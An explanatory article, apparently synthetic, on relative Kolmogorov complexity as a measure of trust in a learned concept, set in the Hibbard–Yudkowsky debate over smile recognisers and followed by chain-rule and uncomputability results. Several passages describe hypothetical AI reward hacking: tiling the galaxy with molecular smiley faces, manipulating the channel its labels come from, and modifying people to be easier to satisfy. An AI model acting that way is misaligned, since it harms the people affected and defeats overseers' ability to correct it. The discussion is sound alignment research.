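# Relative Kolmogorov complexity: how hard a concept is given what is already understood, and how far to trust a classifier that has learned it

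## The dispute about smiles and the measure proposed in reply

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify an object. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. It is named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published papers on it in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff had published the central theorem in 1960, in work on prediction. Relative Kolmogorov complexity accounts for background knowledge by counting only the extra bits needed to describe x when some other string y is already known.

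In April 2012 jacobt, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, proposed using relative Kolmogorov complexity to judge how arbitrary a concept is when a machine has learned it from examples, and so how far to trust it on cases outside those examples. The proposal was a reply in a long-running dispute about whether a machine that has seen many pictures of smiling people has learned what its makers mean by a smile.

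### Program length as a measure

The Python command `print("01" * 500000)` writes 01 half a million times, producing a string of a million binary digits from a program of twenty characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character. A record of a million fair coin tosses is just as long, but it almost certainly has no pattern that a program could use to shorten it. Its shortest program then contains the whole record plus an instruction to print it, so K is close to a million bits. Strings that can be shortened much are rare, because there are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in a million of the 2^n strings of length n can have a complexity more than 20 bits below n.

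Program lengths depend on the programming language, so a definition of K has to fix one. The reference machine is the universal computer, or the language, in which one counts. The choice matters less than one might expect. Let U and V be two reference machines. Someone can write, once and for all, an interpreter: a program for U that reads programs for V and runs them. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. So K on U exceeds K on V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and the two halves together make the invariance theorem:

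|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c depends on the two machines and not on x.

For the million coin tosses a constant of a few thousand bits is negligible. For a short string it can exceed the whole quantity under measurement. Two machines can also disagree about which of two strings is simpler; the theorem guarantees the order only where the gap is larger than 2c. This latitude matters for smiles. One could build a reference machine with a detailed description of human beings among its basic instructions, and on that machine many facts about people would have short programs. (No program can compute K for every string, so anyone who applies the measure has to work with estimates.)

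K applies to strings, and a concept is not obviously a string. The usual approach is to treat a concept as a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as a picture, and answers yes if it falls under the concept and no otherwise. The program's text is a string, so it has a complexity. Many programs give the same answers on every input, and the concept's complexity is the length of the shortest one.

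### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

The dispute goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column by Bill Hibbard, who worked on visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard wanted something better than Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He preferred to give machines the right motives. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones as the source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it.

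Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a vast number of tiny mannequins would also satisfy such a recogniser. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that in any such model human happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He wrote that his own pleasure at the happiness in his wife's voice had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

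Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces and suggested that a machine with enough power might tile the galaxy with them. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this assumed a "poor implementation" of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by a molecular picture. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the story contradicted itself, because its machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

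In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replies that "recognise" can refer to two different abilities. The first is telling two pictures apart, which is trivial because different pictures are different strings of bits, so a test for equality is enough. The second is sorting pictures into yes and no in the way a particular person hopes for. A superintelligence would certainly notice that a molecular smiley face differs from a smiling human, but it would also notice that a child's smile differs from an old man's, and the pixels don't determine which of these differences should change the answer.

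Yudkowsky's August 2008 post *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with two small datasets. The machine trains on the first, which is labelled, and is given the second, which is unlabelled, after it has become very powerful. The table compares the intended concept, which is the rule the labellers had in mind, with a rival classifier that fits the same examples but answers differently on some new inputs.

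| Items | Label in training | Intended concept | Rival classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
| One new smile | none | yes | yes |
| Two new frowns, two new cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | none | no | no |
| Two molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |

The two classifiers agree on all eleven training items. Other classifiers are also candidates, since there are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to label the eleven new items, all consistent with the training labels.

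Yudkowsky also counted the possibilities for real images. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible pictures, a number with nearly twenty thousand digits. A concept labels each picture yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. A learner with no prior preference among concepts would need to see the label of every possible picture before it could identify the right one. Any practical learner therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the classifiers that fit the examples. On his account, this bias almost entirely determines what the learner concludes from the examples, and it may not match what the user has in mind.

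Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army that he wrote "might or might not be fact." Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classifies all 100 of the photographs they held back. But when the Pentagon tries the network on its own photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers' tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-back photographs had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the fault. The fault was revealed by a distribution shift, a change in the source of the data between training and use.

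The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it through dozens of retellings back to 1992 and shows that the details vary. In some versions the network learned to recognize the clouds, and in others the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story likely began with a question at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested to a speaker that his network might only have told a bright picture from a dim one. An Army-sponsored project of that decade did try to find tanks in aerial photographs, but its published paper mentions no such failure, and the researchers were already processing their images in a way that removed absolute brightness. The story is therefore weak evidence about how often networks go wrong like this, but the argument from the two datasets does not depend on it.

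Hibbard's best reply came three days after Yudkowsky's e-mail, in his second *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He pointed out that people constantly rely on shared classifications and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent learner would match that consensus if it was rewarded for learning classifications that agree with humans'. He had by then replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought that this moved the problem without solving it, because "agreement" is another concept the machine must learn from examples. The machine might fill space with things that resemble programmers saying yes, in whatever sense of resemblance it had learned.

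Continuing feedback helps because it supplies labels for new cases as they arise, which Yudkowsky's two fixed datasets leave out. But a powerful machine could influence the channel that the labels come from. In that case, Hibbard's appeal to consensus assumes the point in dispute, that the machine has the right notion of whose agreement counts. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different kind of error. A machine built on his plan would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. After that, he regarded the argument about smiley faces as moot.

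The datasets show that examples alone cannot single out the intended concept, but whether a learner would settle on the smiley faces depends on its inductive bias. A preference for short programs, for example, is a very strong bias. It sets aside nearly all of the 2^(2^65536) concepts, because they have no program much shorter than a complete list of answers. Whether it also favours people over smiley faces depends on which of the two concepts has the shorter program.

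### Compressing the concepts together with the data

In the 2012 post jacobt granted that a plain preference for short programs would get this wrong. A smile is simple to someone who already has the concepts "happy" and "person", because it is the expression of a happy person. A program that starts from nothing has to define both concepts, which takes far more bits than defining "contains something that passes a smiley-face recogniser". Yudkowsky had used "magical categories" for simple little words that people expect to specify all of a machine's desired behaviour. jacobt used the phrase for concepts that have a high Kolmogorov complexity but that people find simple.

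jacobt suggested that people find these concepts simple because they use them all the time to explain things. For example, they might explain the arrangement of pixels in a video by saying that it shows a person who is happy because he is eating chocolate. The same concepts might become simple for a learner that had to explain the same kind of material. The suggested procedure is as follows.

1. Collect a large dataset from various societies: photographs, text, historical records and so on.
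2. Draw up a long list of categories, for instance one for each noun in a list, and decide for each category which pieces of data belong to it.
3. Find classifiers for all the categories at once, choosing them so as to minimise K(dataset + classifier 1 + … + classifier n). The sign + joins strings, with a separator to mark where one ends and the next begins.
4. For a new category, look among the classifiers that match the given examples for the one that minimises K(dataset + classifier 1 + … + classifier n + new classifier).

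The measure depends on compressing the data and the classifiers together as a single string. A program that reproduces millions of photographs and documents about people can be shorter if it contains a general model of a person and uses it to fill in the details. Once the program contains that model, a classifier that uses it adds little to the program's length.

In an invented example, a model of persons takes 1,000,000 bits, a model of happiness takes 200,000, and the instruction that combines them into "expression of a happy person" takes another 500. A smiley-face recogniser takes 20,000. Starting from nothing, the intended concept takes 1,200,500 bits, so the smiley-face recogniser is much simpler. If the compressed dataset already contains the models of persons and happiness, the intended concept adds only 500 bits. The smiley-face recogniser still adds 20,000, provided that the compressed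 dataset does not already contain it too.

The quantity that changed in this example is what jacobt called relative complexity:

K(x|y) = K(x + y) − K(y).

Take the shortest program for x and y together and subtract the length of the shortest program for y alone. In jacobt's words this is how complex x is "if you already understand y." Here y is the background, the string that counts as already understood, and it consists of the dataset together with the other classifiers. (jacobt did not know a standard name for the quantity. Textbooks use the same notation for a close relative, conditional complexity, which they define directly as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it is handed y as input.)

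Step 4 of the procedure already uses this quantity, though jacobt did not spell out the connection. While the learner searches for a new classifier, the dataset and the earlier classifiers stay fixed, so K(y) is the same for every candidate. Minimising K(x + y) therefore selects the same classifier as minimising K(x + y) − K(y). The subtraction matters when judging how good that classifier is, because K(x + y) for a large dataset may run to billions of bits whatever the classifier, and subtracting K(y) leaves only the bits the classifier adds.

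jacobt's use for that share was a rule of trust: a classifier deserves trust in inverse proportion to its complexity relative to the dataset and the other classifiers. With the invented figures, the classifier that adds 500 bits would earn forty times the trust of the one that adds 20,000. The reason given is that a classifier which remains long even after it has borrowed everything useful from the background contains a lot that nothing else supports. It is more arbitrary, and so more likely to be wrong on new data. This is an intuition and not a derivation. The rule has no unit either, and jacobt did not say whether "trust" means a probability of being right, an expected error rate or just a ranking.

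### What jacobt hoped for and what remained open

"Friendly AI" was the forum's name for artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people, and jacobt believed that every serious proposal for it needed concepts such as "person" and "volition", which someone would have to write down or a machine would have to learn. In the post, jacobt hoped that a machine could learn them by compression, which would make the problem much easier.

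jacobt applied the same reasoning to goals in general. The orthogonality thesis holds that a powerful optimising program can have any goal. A stronger form adds that the optimiser and its goals are separate, so that K(AI) is about K(optimiser) + K(goals). jacobt expected this to fail for human goals. An optimiser already needs a model of persons to predict a world full of them, and a goal about persons can reuse that model, so K(AI) would be less than the sum. The complexity of human values would then be no obstacle in itself, as long as it is low relative to data that people can supply or to what the machine learns in order to optimise.

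That condition separates jacobt's hope from the pessimism of Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that some of the information is absent from the data. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, he wrote, cannot settle whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, since no one in ancient Greece was on life support and the considerations that matter never affected a label. Compression can give a concept a short description if the data already rely on it, but it cannot recover a judgement that nobody has yet made. jacobt's wide collection of texts and records answers part of this objection, because people write down their moral arguments as well as their labels, but it does not answer the part about cases that no one has imagined.

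jacobt listed some of the gaps openly. The post gives no method for the compression itself and passes over that step as a hard problem which anyone who builds intelligent machines will face. A classifier for data is also a long way from a decision. To judge actions, a machine would need examples of situations and actions with the label good or not good, and before it could use them it would have to produce its own description of the situation it was in. jacobt did not recommend building a Friendly AI in exactly this way, and claimed only that sufficiently advanced machine learning could learn such concepts.

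The post is a sketch, with no experiment, dataset, trained classifier or estimate of any relative complexity. jacobt mentioned work on a programming language for generative models (programs that assign probabilities to data), which might one day do the compressing. jacobt thought that robust success with a few magical categories on the hardware of the day would be strong evidence for the approach and against the smiley-face scenario.

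A commenter thought the idea "non-impossible" but raised two difficulties. Humans have their categories because they are useful as well as simple, and a machine might need human resources and an interest in human activities to arrive at the same ones. jacobt partly agreed but replied that some categories are useful to almost anyone. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could hardly understand human films and documents if it confused people with other things. This is plausible for "person" but less so for a category like "obligation", which jacobt also hoped to learn, since a machine can predict what people will call an obligation without using that category for any purpose of its own.

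The second difficulty was that a machine might form thousands of categories, many close to human ones, and its makers would still have to pick out the one they wanted without knowing beforehand how the machine represented it. jacobt proposed pointing to it with examples. Someone shown a few pictures of oranges and a few of other things will find the right category because it is simple to them. This works for oranges because the people choosing the pictures and the people looking at them have the same background. The three smiles and eight other items in Yudkowsky's first dataset point to the intended concept only if it adds fewer bits than the smiley-face recogniser, and jacobt had measured neither.

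## What the formula measures

The formula K(x + y) − K(y) finds the cost of x by subtraction, whereas conditional complexity, the textbook notion, measures it directly. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains the idea with a message. Someone who wants to send x to a friend in as few bits as possible can send less if the friend already has a similar string y. In symbols, let D be a reference machine that takes a program p and a second input y. Then

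K(x|y) = the length of the shortest p for which D(p, y) = x.

The length of the second input does not count toward the complexity. From here on, K(x|y) means conditional complexity, as it does in textbooks, and "relative complexity" means jacobt's subtraction.

The name "relative complexity" is older than jacobt's post. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM, initially used it for the length of the shortest program that produces x from y. He wanted the complexity of y plus the relative complexity of x to equal the complexity of the pair, to within a fixed number of bits. Under that definition the difference between the two can grow without limit, so he gave the program a shortest program for y as input instead of y itself. With this change, the textbook quantity and jacobt's subtraction agree up to a constant,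 by a theorem called the chain rule.

### The chain rule

Kolmogorov complexity has two versions, with slightly different chain rules. Plain complexity, usually written C, allows any string of bits as a program. Prefix complexity, written K, allows only self-delimiting programs, meaning no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends. For a single string, the two differ by at most a logarithmic term.

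jacobt's K is naturally the prefix version. The post, *are magical categories relatively simple*, defines it as the length of the shortest pair of a program and its input. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start from the same definition and show that it amounts to prefix complexity for every programming language they know of, because a syntactically complete program marks its own end.

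For plain complexity the rule reads

C(x, y) = C(y) + C(x|y) + O(log n),

where C(x, y) is the complexity of the pair, n is the length of the longer string, and O(log n) is an error of at most some fixed multiple of log n. (Logarithms here are to base 2. O(1) is an error that stays below a constant.) How one joins the two strings, with a separator or otherwise, changes C(x, y) by at most a constant.

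One direction of the rule is easy to prove. Let q be a shortest program for y and p a shortest program that turns y into x. Together they describe the pair, since running q gives y and running p on y gives x. To mark where p stops and q starts, Shen puts the length of p in front, in binary with every digit doubled, followed by the marker 01. If p has 500 bits, its length is a nine-digit binary number, so the doubled digits and the marker take 20 bits. The complexity of the pair is therefore at most C(y) + C(x|y) plus a logarithmic term.

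The harder half is showing that no program for the pair can be much shorter than this. The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that C(x, y) is 1,000. If we run all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel and list every pair they output, the list includes (x, y) and has fewer than 2^1001 pairs, because there are fewer than 2^1001 such programs. Suppose also that between 2^300 and 2^301 of the listed pairs have y as their second member.

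- Someone who has y can identify x by its position among those pairs, which takes 301 bits.
- Fewer than 2^701 strings can occur in 2^300 pairs or more, because otherwise the list would be too long. Since y is one of these strings, its position among them takes 701 bits.

The two recipes together take 1,002 bits, plus the bits needed to state the numbers 1,000 and 300, which they rely on. The choice of 300 does not matter, because if y occurs in more pairs, y takes fewer bits to describe and x takes correspondingly more once y is known. So C(y) + C(x|y) cannot exceed C(x, y) by more than a logarithmic term.

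Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved this version. Levin later found an exact one for prefix complexity, according to Bauwens and Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*; Grünwald and Vitányi credit it to a 1974 paper by Péter Gács. Let y* be a shortest program for y. Then

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y*) + O(1).

The easy half no longer needs a label, because y* marks its own end. In Chaitin's proof, a machine reads y*, runs it to get y, and then gives y* to the second program, which computes x.

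The proof of the other half gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024. The weights of all self-delimiting programs add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the weights for a list of lengths add up to at most 1, there are self-delimiting programs with those lengths. For a fixed y, let each string x have the weight 2^(−K(x, y)). By Levin's coding theorem, a string whose programs have a large total weight must also have a short program, so these weights add up to at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)). Anyone who knows K(y) can multiply the weights by 2^K(y), and the total is then at most a constant. Each x can therefore be assigned a program of K(x, y) − K(y) bits, up to a constant, that computes x from y and K(y).

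*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines. The multiplication requires the number K(y), which y* supplies through its length and y alone does not. (Bauwens and Shen found an exact formula for plain complexity too, but there both terms on the right take the complexity of the whole pair as an extra input.)

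### Having the data and understanding them

Moving K(y) to the other side of the exact rule gives

K(x, y) − K(y) = K(x|y*) + O(1).

The left side is jacobt's formula, so it measures how complex x is to someone who has the shortest description of y. This gives "if you already understand y" a precise meaning. On this reading, understanding a dataset means having the shortest program that generates it, which uses every regularity in the data that would save bits.

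A learner with y* has only a little more information than a learner with y, namely the number K(y). Running y* gives y, and the length of y* is K(y). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes how to recover a shortest program from y and K(y) by running all programs in parallel and taking the first one of length K(y) that outputs y. So K(x|y) can exceed K(x|y*) by at most the number of bits needed to write down K(y), plus a constant.

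If the background y is 10^12 bits long, K(y) is at most about 10^12. Grünwald and Vitányi give a self-delimiting code that writes a number n in log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits. For n = 10^12 the terms are 39.9, 10.6 and 1, so writing down K(y) takes at most about 50 bits. The plain chain rule has a logarithmic term because of these extra bits, and Grünwald and Vitányi note that the term is unavoidable when the condition is y itself.

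"Understanding" is therefore a much weaker requirement here than in ordinary speech. A learner that has only stored 10^12 bits of photographs and text is at most about 50 bits plus a constant behind one that has compressed them perfectly. The difference between them is the computation needed to find y*. Nobody could run all the required programs for a real dataset, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. jacobt expected the concept "person" to emerge from compressing the data, but under the formula it is already almost fully available in the raw files, whether or not anyone has found it.

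### Some small cases

Let y be a record of a million coin tosses with no pattern in it, so that K(y) is about a million bits. The table compares y with four other strings. The figures omit constants and logarithmic terms.

| x | K(x) | Bits x adds to y | Bits y adds to x | Shared bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same record | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The record with heads and tails swapped | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
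| A separate record of a million tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The first 1,000 tosses of y | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

When x equals y, the program for y needs only one more instruction, to output the string twice. Swapping heads and tails takes another short instruction. Some transformations also need a number. If x is y shifted by some number of places, with the end wrapped round to the front, the shift can be anything up to a million and takes about 30 bits to state in Grünwald and Vitányi's code. Each of these strings would still take a million bits on its own.

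If x and y are two separate records, y almost certainly doesn't help describe x, so x takes as many bits to describe with y as without it. The plain chain rule has an error term of log n, which is too large to settle whether joining two random n-bit strings that share almost no information gives a string as random as its parts. *Symmetry of Information* (2012) addresses this question by proving a sharper relation for strings whose complexity is itself easy to describe.

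The last row shows that the order of x and y matters. Someone who has the whole record can get the first 1,000 tosses with an instruction of a few dozen bits, but someone who has only the first 1,000 still needs the other 999,000. The difference is likely to be just as lopsided for a classifier and its dataset. Describing the classifier may take only a few hundred bits once you have the dataset, but describing the dataset takes billions even if you have the classifier.

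The number of shared bits, however, is the same in both directions. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information in y about x as K(x) − K(x|y*), the number of bits y saves in describing x. By the chain rule this equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which doesn't change when x and y are swapped. In the last row, y saves all 1,000 bits of x, and x saves 1,000 of the million bits of y.

Relative complexity is K(x) minus the shared bits. It can be low because x shares most of its bits with the background or because x is short to begin with. In the invented example about smiles, the intended concept takes 1,200,500 bits to describe without the background and shares 1,200,000 with it, so it adds 500. A crude rule such as "the top half of the picture is brighter than the bottom half" might also add 500 bits, because it is only 500 bits long and shares none of them with the background. Under jacobt's rule,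 the two would deserve equal trust, because jacobt's reason for the rule is that a long remainder is arbitrary, and neither has one. But judging how much of a classifier the data support also requires looking at the shared bits.

### The background as a library

Giving every program the same y as an input amounts to building y into the reference machine. Shen's proof fixes y in the two-input machine D(p, y), which leaves a machine with one input, p. Complexity given y is therefore ordinary complexity on a different machine, and by the invariance theorem it differs from K(x) by at most a constant. That constant depends on y and can be about as large as K(y), because a program for the original machine may have to contain a description of y.

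Programmers do something similar when they use a library. A script that imports a face recogniser may be three lines long, and nobody counts the recogniser's code as part of it. jacobt's proposal can be read as a way to choose the reference machine, whose basic instructions would come from whatever helps compress the data rather than from a designer's definition of a person.

The original reference machine still affects the result. Switching to another one can change K(x + y) and K(y) by up to c bits each, so their difference can change by up to 2c. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) remarks that the constant between LISP and Python may be large but is irrelevant for strings that are long enough. Here, what x adds must be long compared with c, however long the background is, because the subtraction removes the background's bits but leaves the constant.

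Most theorems leave such constants unspecified. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin defined a universal machine in his own version of LISP and found that a constant in his theory was 432 bits on it. That constant is not the distance between two languages, and an interpreter for all of Python would take far more bits, but 432 is already close to the 500 bits that the intended concept adds in the invented example. Grünwald and Vitányi write that a statement of the form K(a) = b is not very meaningful, and a relative complexity of 500 bits is a statement of that form. The gap of 19,500 bits between the two smile classifiers is more reliable, because it keeps its sign on any other machine as long as c is below 9,750. jacobt's rule of inverse proportion is especially sensitive to the choice of machine near zero. It assigns ten times as much trust to a classifier that adds 5 bits as to one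 that adds 50, and a small change of machine could reverse their order.

Muhlstein (2020) shows in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite set of hypotheses, one can write a description language that puts them in any order of length by choosing which ones get the short code words. The smiley-face recogniser, for example, could have a one-bit code word. Because one can choose the language after seeing the data, no finite amount of data protects against this.

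Such a language seems contrived, and describing it in an ordinary language takes many bits. Muhlstein replies that describing an ordinary language in the contrived one also takes many bits, so there's no neutral standpoint from which either is simpler. This rules out a proof that the usual languages are the right ones. One can still check whether a comparison comes out the same in several languages that people designed for other purposes, and distrust it if it doesn't.

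A rich background also makes the choice among ordinary languages less important. Suppose one person measures K(x|y) in LISP and another in Python, and the dataset y contains the source code of an interpreter for each language, written in the other. The LISP user can then run any Python program by pointing to the Python interpreter's location in y, which takes perhaps 50 bits for a dataset of 10^12. The Python user can do the same in reverse. Their results will therefore differ by at most about 50 bits plus a little code to start the interpreter. This doesn't work for the contrived language, because nothing in the dataset describes it.

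### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), thinks that K is the wrong quantity to start from. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* he argues that a function can also be simple because a great many programs compute it. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin somewhere, perhaps in the middle of the room or in one of its corners, and has to choose which way the axes point. These choices lengthen the code. But since every choice leads to a program of about the same length, Soares thinks they should not count as complexity. His replacement adds up the weights of all the programs p that compute a function f:

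alt-complexity of f = −log Σ 2^(−length of p).

If f has only one program, the formula gives that program's length. Two programs of 17 bits count as much as one of 16, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one that is 8 bits shorter. The result is also the surprise, in bits, of learning that f is the true function under Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights each program as the formula does. This surprise is the cross-entropy in Soares's title. Suppose that, after some data, the only programs that still matter are one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. Their total weights are 2/32 and 3/32, so Solomonoff induction gives the 1 a probability of 60%, although the shortest program predicts a 0.

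For strings, the coding theorem resolves most of this. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) states that K(x) equals −log of the total weight of all programs for x, up to a constant. A string with enough long programs must therefore also have a shorter one. Suppose that a string has 2^100 programs of 1,100 bits each, with a total weight of 2^−1000. A bookkeeping program can run all programs in parallel, add up the weight behind each output, and assign a code word of about n bits to any output whose total reaches 2^−n. The string then has a description of about 1,000 bits, plus the length of the bookkeeping program.

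Commenters pointed this out to Soares, and he added it to his post. He now doubts that K causes as much trouble in the theory as he had supposed, but he still argues that the universe looks simpler by his measure than by K, because physical laws seem to require arbitrary choices of convention that don't affect what happens. If the constant were 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could still outweigh the shortest one by a factor of about a thousand, and he thinks our universe may come close to that limit. This could be right for a given language, but the constant depends on the language. On a machine that has the bookkeeping program as a basic instruction, the gap shrinks to a few bits, which also reduces any advantage his measure has in describing physics.

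A classifier is a function, so the theorem for strings does not apply to it directly. It applies indirectly when the inputs are pictures 256 pixels on a side, because the full list of the classifier's answers is then a finite string of 2^65536 bits. A few extra instructions can turn a program for the classifier into one that prints this list, or the reverse, so K and alt-complexity again differ by at most a constant. The argument fails for inputs of unlimited size, because no program can determine in general whether two programs agree on every input.

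Soares's objection matters more when someone measures a particular program rather than the shortest one. In a neural network with a layer of 1,000 interchangeable units, there are 1000! ways to arrange the units, along with their connections, without changing any answer. A code length computed from the network's weights may therefore include up to log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, bits that only specify the order of the units. That is about seventeen times what the intended concept adds in the invented example. K does not include these extra bits, since the shortest program can list the units in whatever order takes the fewest bits to describe.

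## What can and cannot be computed

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. With small changes, the proof also covers conditional complexity and jacobt's difference.

### The search that defeats itself

Suppose a program M computes K(x) for every string x. A second program can then run M on each string in order of length until it finds one whose complexity is above n, and print that string. Such a string always exists, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.

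The second program consists of M, the search loop and the number n. In an invented example, M takes 10,000 bits and the search loop takes 1,000. If n is 1,000,000, it takes about 30 bits in Grünwald and Vitányi's code, so the whole program has about 11,030 bits. But it prints a string that, if M is correct, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. A longer M would not avoid the contradiction, because one can choose a larger n, and writing n down takes only slightly more than log n bits.

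The proof rules out a single program that works for all strings. A program could still contain a table of correct values for a thousand strings, but someone would have to find those values first.

For conditional complexity, suppose that M computes K(x|y) for every x, given some fixed background y. The search program now takes y as its second input and prints the first x for which K(x|y) is above 1,000,000. The length of y doesn't count toward K(x|y), so about 11,030 bits are again enough to get x from y, which contradicts K(x|y) being above 1,000,000. The argument works for every y, so even a very rich background does not make the complexity of everything else computable.

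jacobt's difference, K(x + y) − K(y), fails in the same way. Put the shortest program for y in front of the search program. Together they output y and then x, so x adds only about 11,030 bits to K(y), although the search chose x because it was supposed to add more than a million.

### Bounds from above and below

Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, since the length of any program that prints x is one. A search for better bounds can start with a program that contains x and then run all other programs in parallel, with the first program running for one step, the first two for two steps, and so on. Whenever a program shorter than the current bound halts and prints x, its length becomes the new bound. The shortest program for x eventually halts, and from then on the bound equals K(x). A function is upper semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of it that never increase and that converge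 to its value. K(x|y) is upper semicomputable too, because the same search works when every program receives y as input.

In general, nobody can tell when the bound has stopped falling. If the bound is 500 bits, some shorter programs may still be running, and any of them might yet print x. No general method can decide which of them will halt.

Lower bounds are much harder to get. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) adapts the uncomputability proof to show why. Suppose a procedure for certifying lower bounds on K eventually certified, for every n, that some string has complexity above n. A short program could run the procedure until the first such certificate appeared and then print the string. The program's length grows only like log n, so for large n the string's complexity is below n and the certificate is false.

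Chaitin's incompleteness theorem applies this argument to mathematical proofs. For any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly every record of a million coin tosses has a complexity close to a million bits, so we can be almost certain that a particular record does, even though such a system cannot prove it.

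The comparison of the two smile classifiers has the same weakness. A programmer can show that the intended concept adds at most 500 bits by writing a 500-bit program that produces it from the background. But nobody can show that the smiley-face recogniser adds at least 20,000 bits, because someone might still find a shorter program. The claim that the intended concept is simpler needs both bounds, and the only evidence for the lower bound is that people have looked for a shorter program and failed.

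### Subtracting one upper bound from another

jacobt's formula makes matters worse, because it subtracts K(y). If the bound on K(x + y) is a bits too high and the bound on K(y) is b bits too high, then

estimate = true value + a − b.

Both errors are unknown, and either can be the larger. The figures below are invented.

| | K(x + y) | K(y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1,000,050 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
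| First pair of upper bounds | 1,200,400 | 1,200,000 | 400 |
| Second pair of upper bounds | 1,199,900 | 1,200,000 | −100 |

Every bound in the table is valid but about 20% too high. That error is about 200,000 bits, or 4,000 times the quantity being measured, so the difference between the bounds on K(x + y) and K(y) depends almost entirely on how closely their errors happen to cancel. A longer search does not reliably improve this estimate, because a better bound on K(x + y) lowers it and a better bound on K(y) raises it.

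A negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong. Adding a short instruction to discard x turns a program of 1,199,900 bits for x and y together into a program for y alone. The bound of 1,200,000 bits on K(y) was therefore too high, and correcting it raises the estimate to about zero. The corrected estimate is still not 50, and the calculation doesn't show how large the error is.

It's safer to bound the conditional complexity K(x|y) directly, by searching for a program that turns y into x. The length of any such program is an upper bound on K(x|y) and, up to a constant, on jacobt's difference. For a background of 10^12 bits, K(x|y) exceeds that difference by at most about 50 bits plus a constant, so the bound found by searching eventually comes within about that margin of the difference.

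The search cannot always close this remaining gap, because no procedure can converge from above to the exact value of jacobt's difference. If one could, anyone who had y could use it to list all the numbers that add no more than a given constant to y in jacobt's sense. For a suitable constant, the number K(y) would be on the list, because the shortest program for y reveals its own length. The list would have a bounded number of entries, so a fixed number of bits would identify K(y). But for some strings y of n bits, as Bauwens and Blinnikov recall, K(y) takes about log n bits to describe even when y is given.

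### The same problem with a ratio

The normalized information distance is a related measure of how different two strings are:

N(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance is close to 0 for strings that are nearly the same and close to 1 for strings that share no information. Researchers have replaced K with the output length of ordinary compressors and used the result for tasks from clustering music to forecasting hurricanes. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010), in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*, proved that no program can approach the true distance through estimates that only decrease or only increase.

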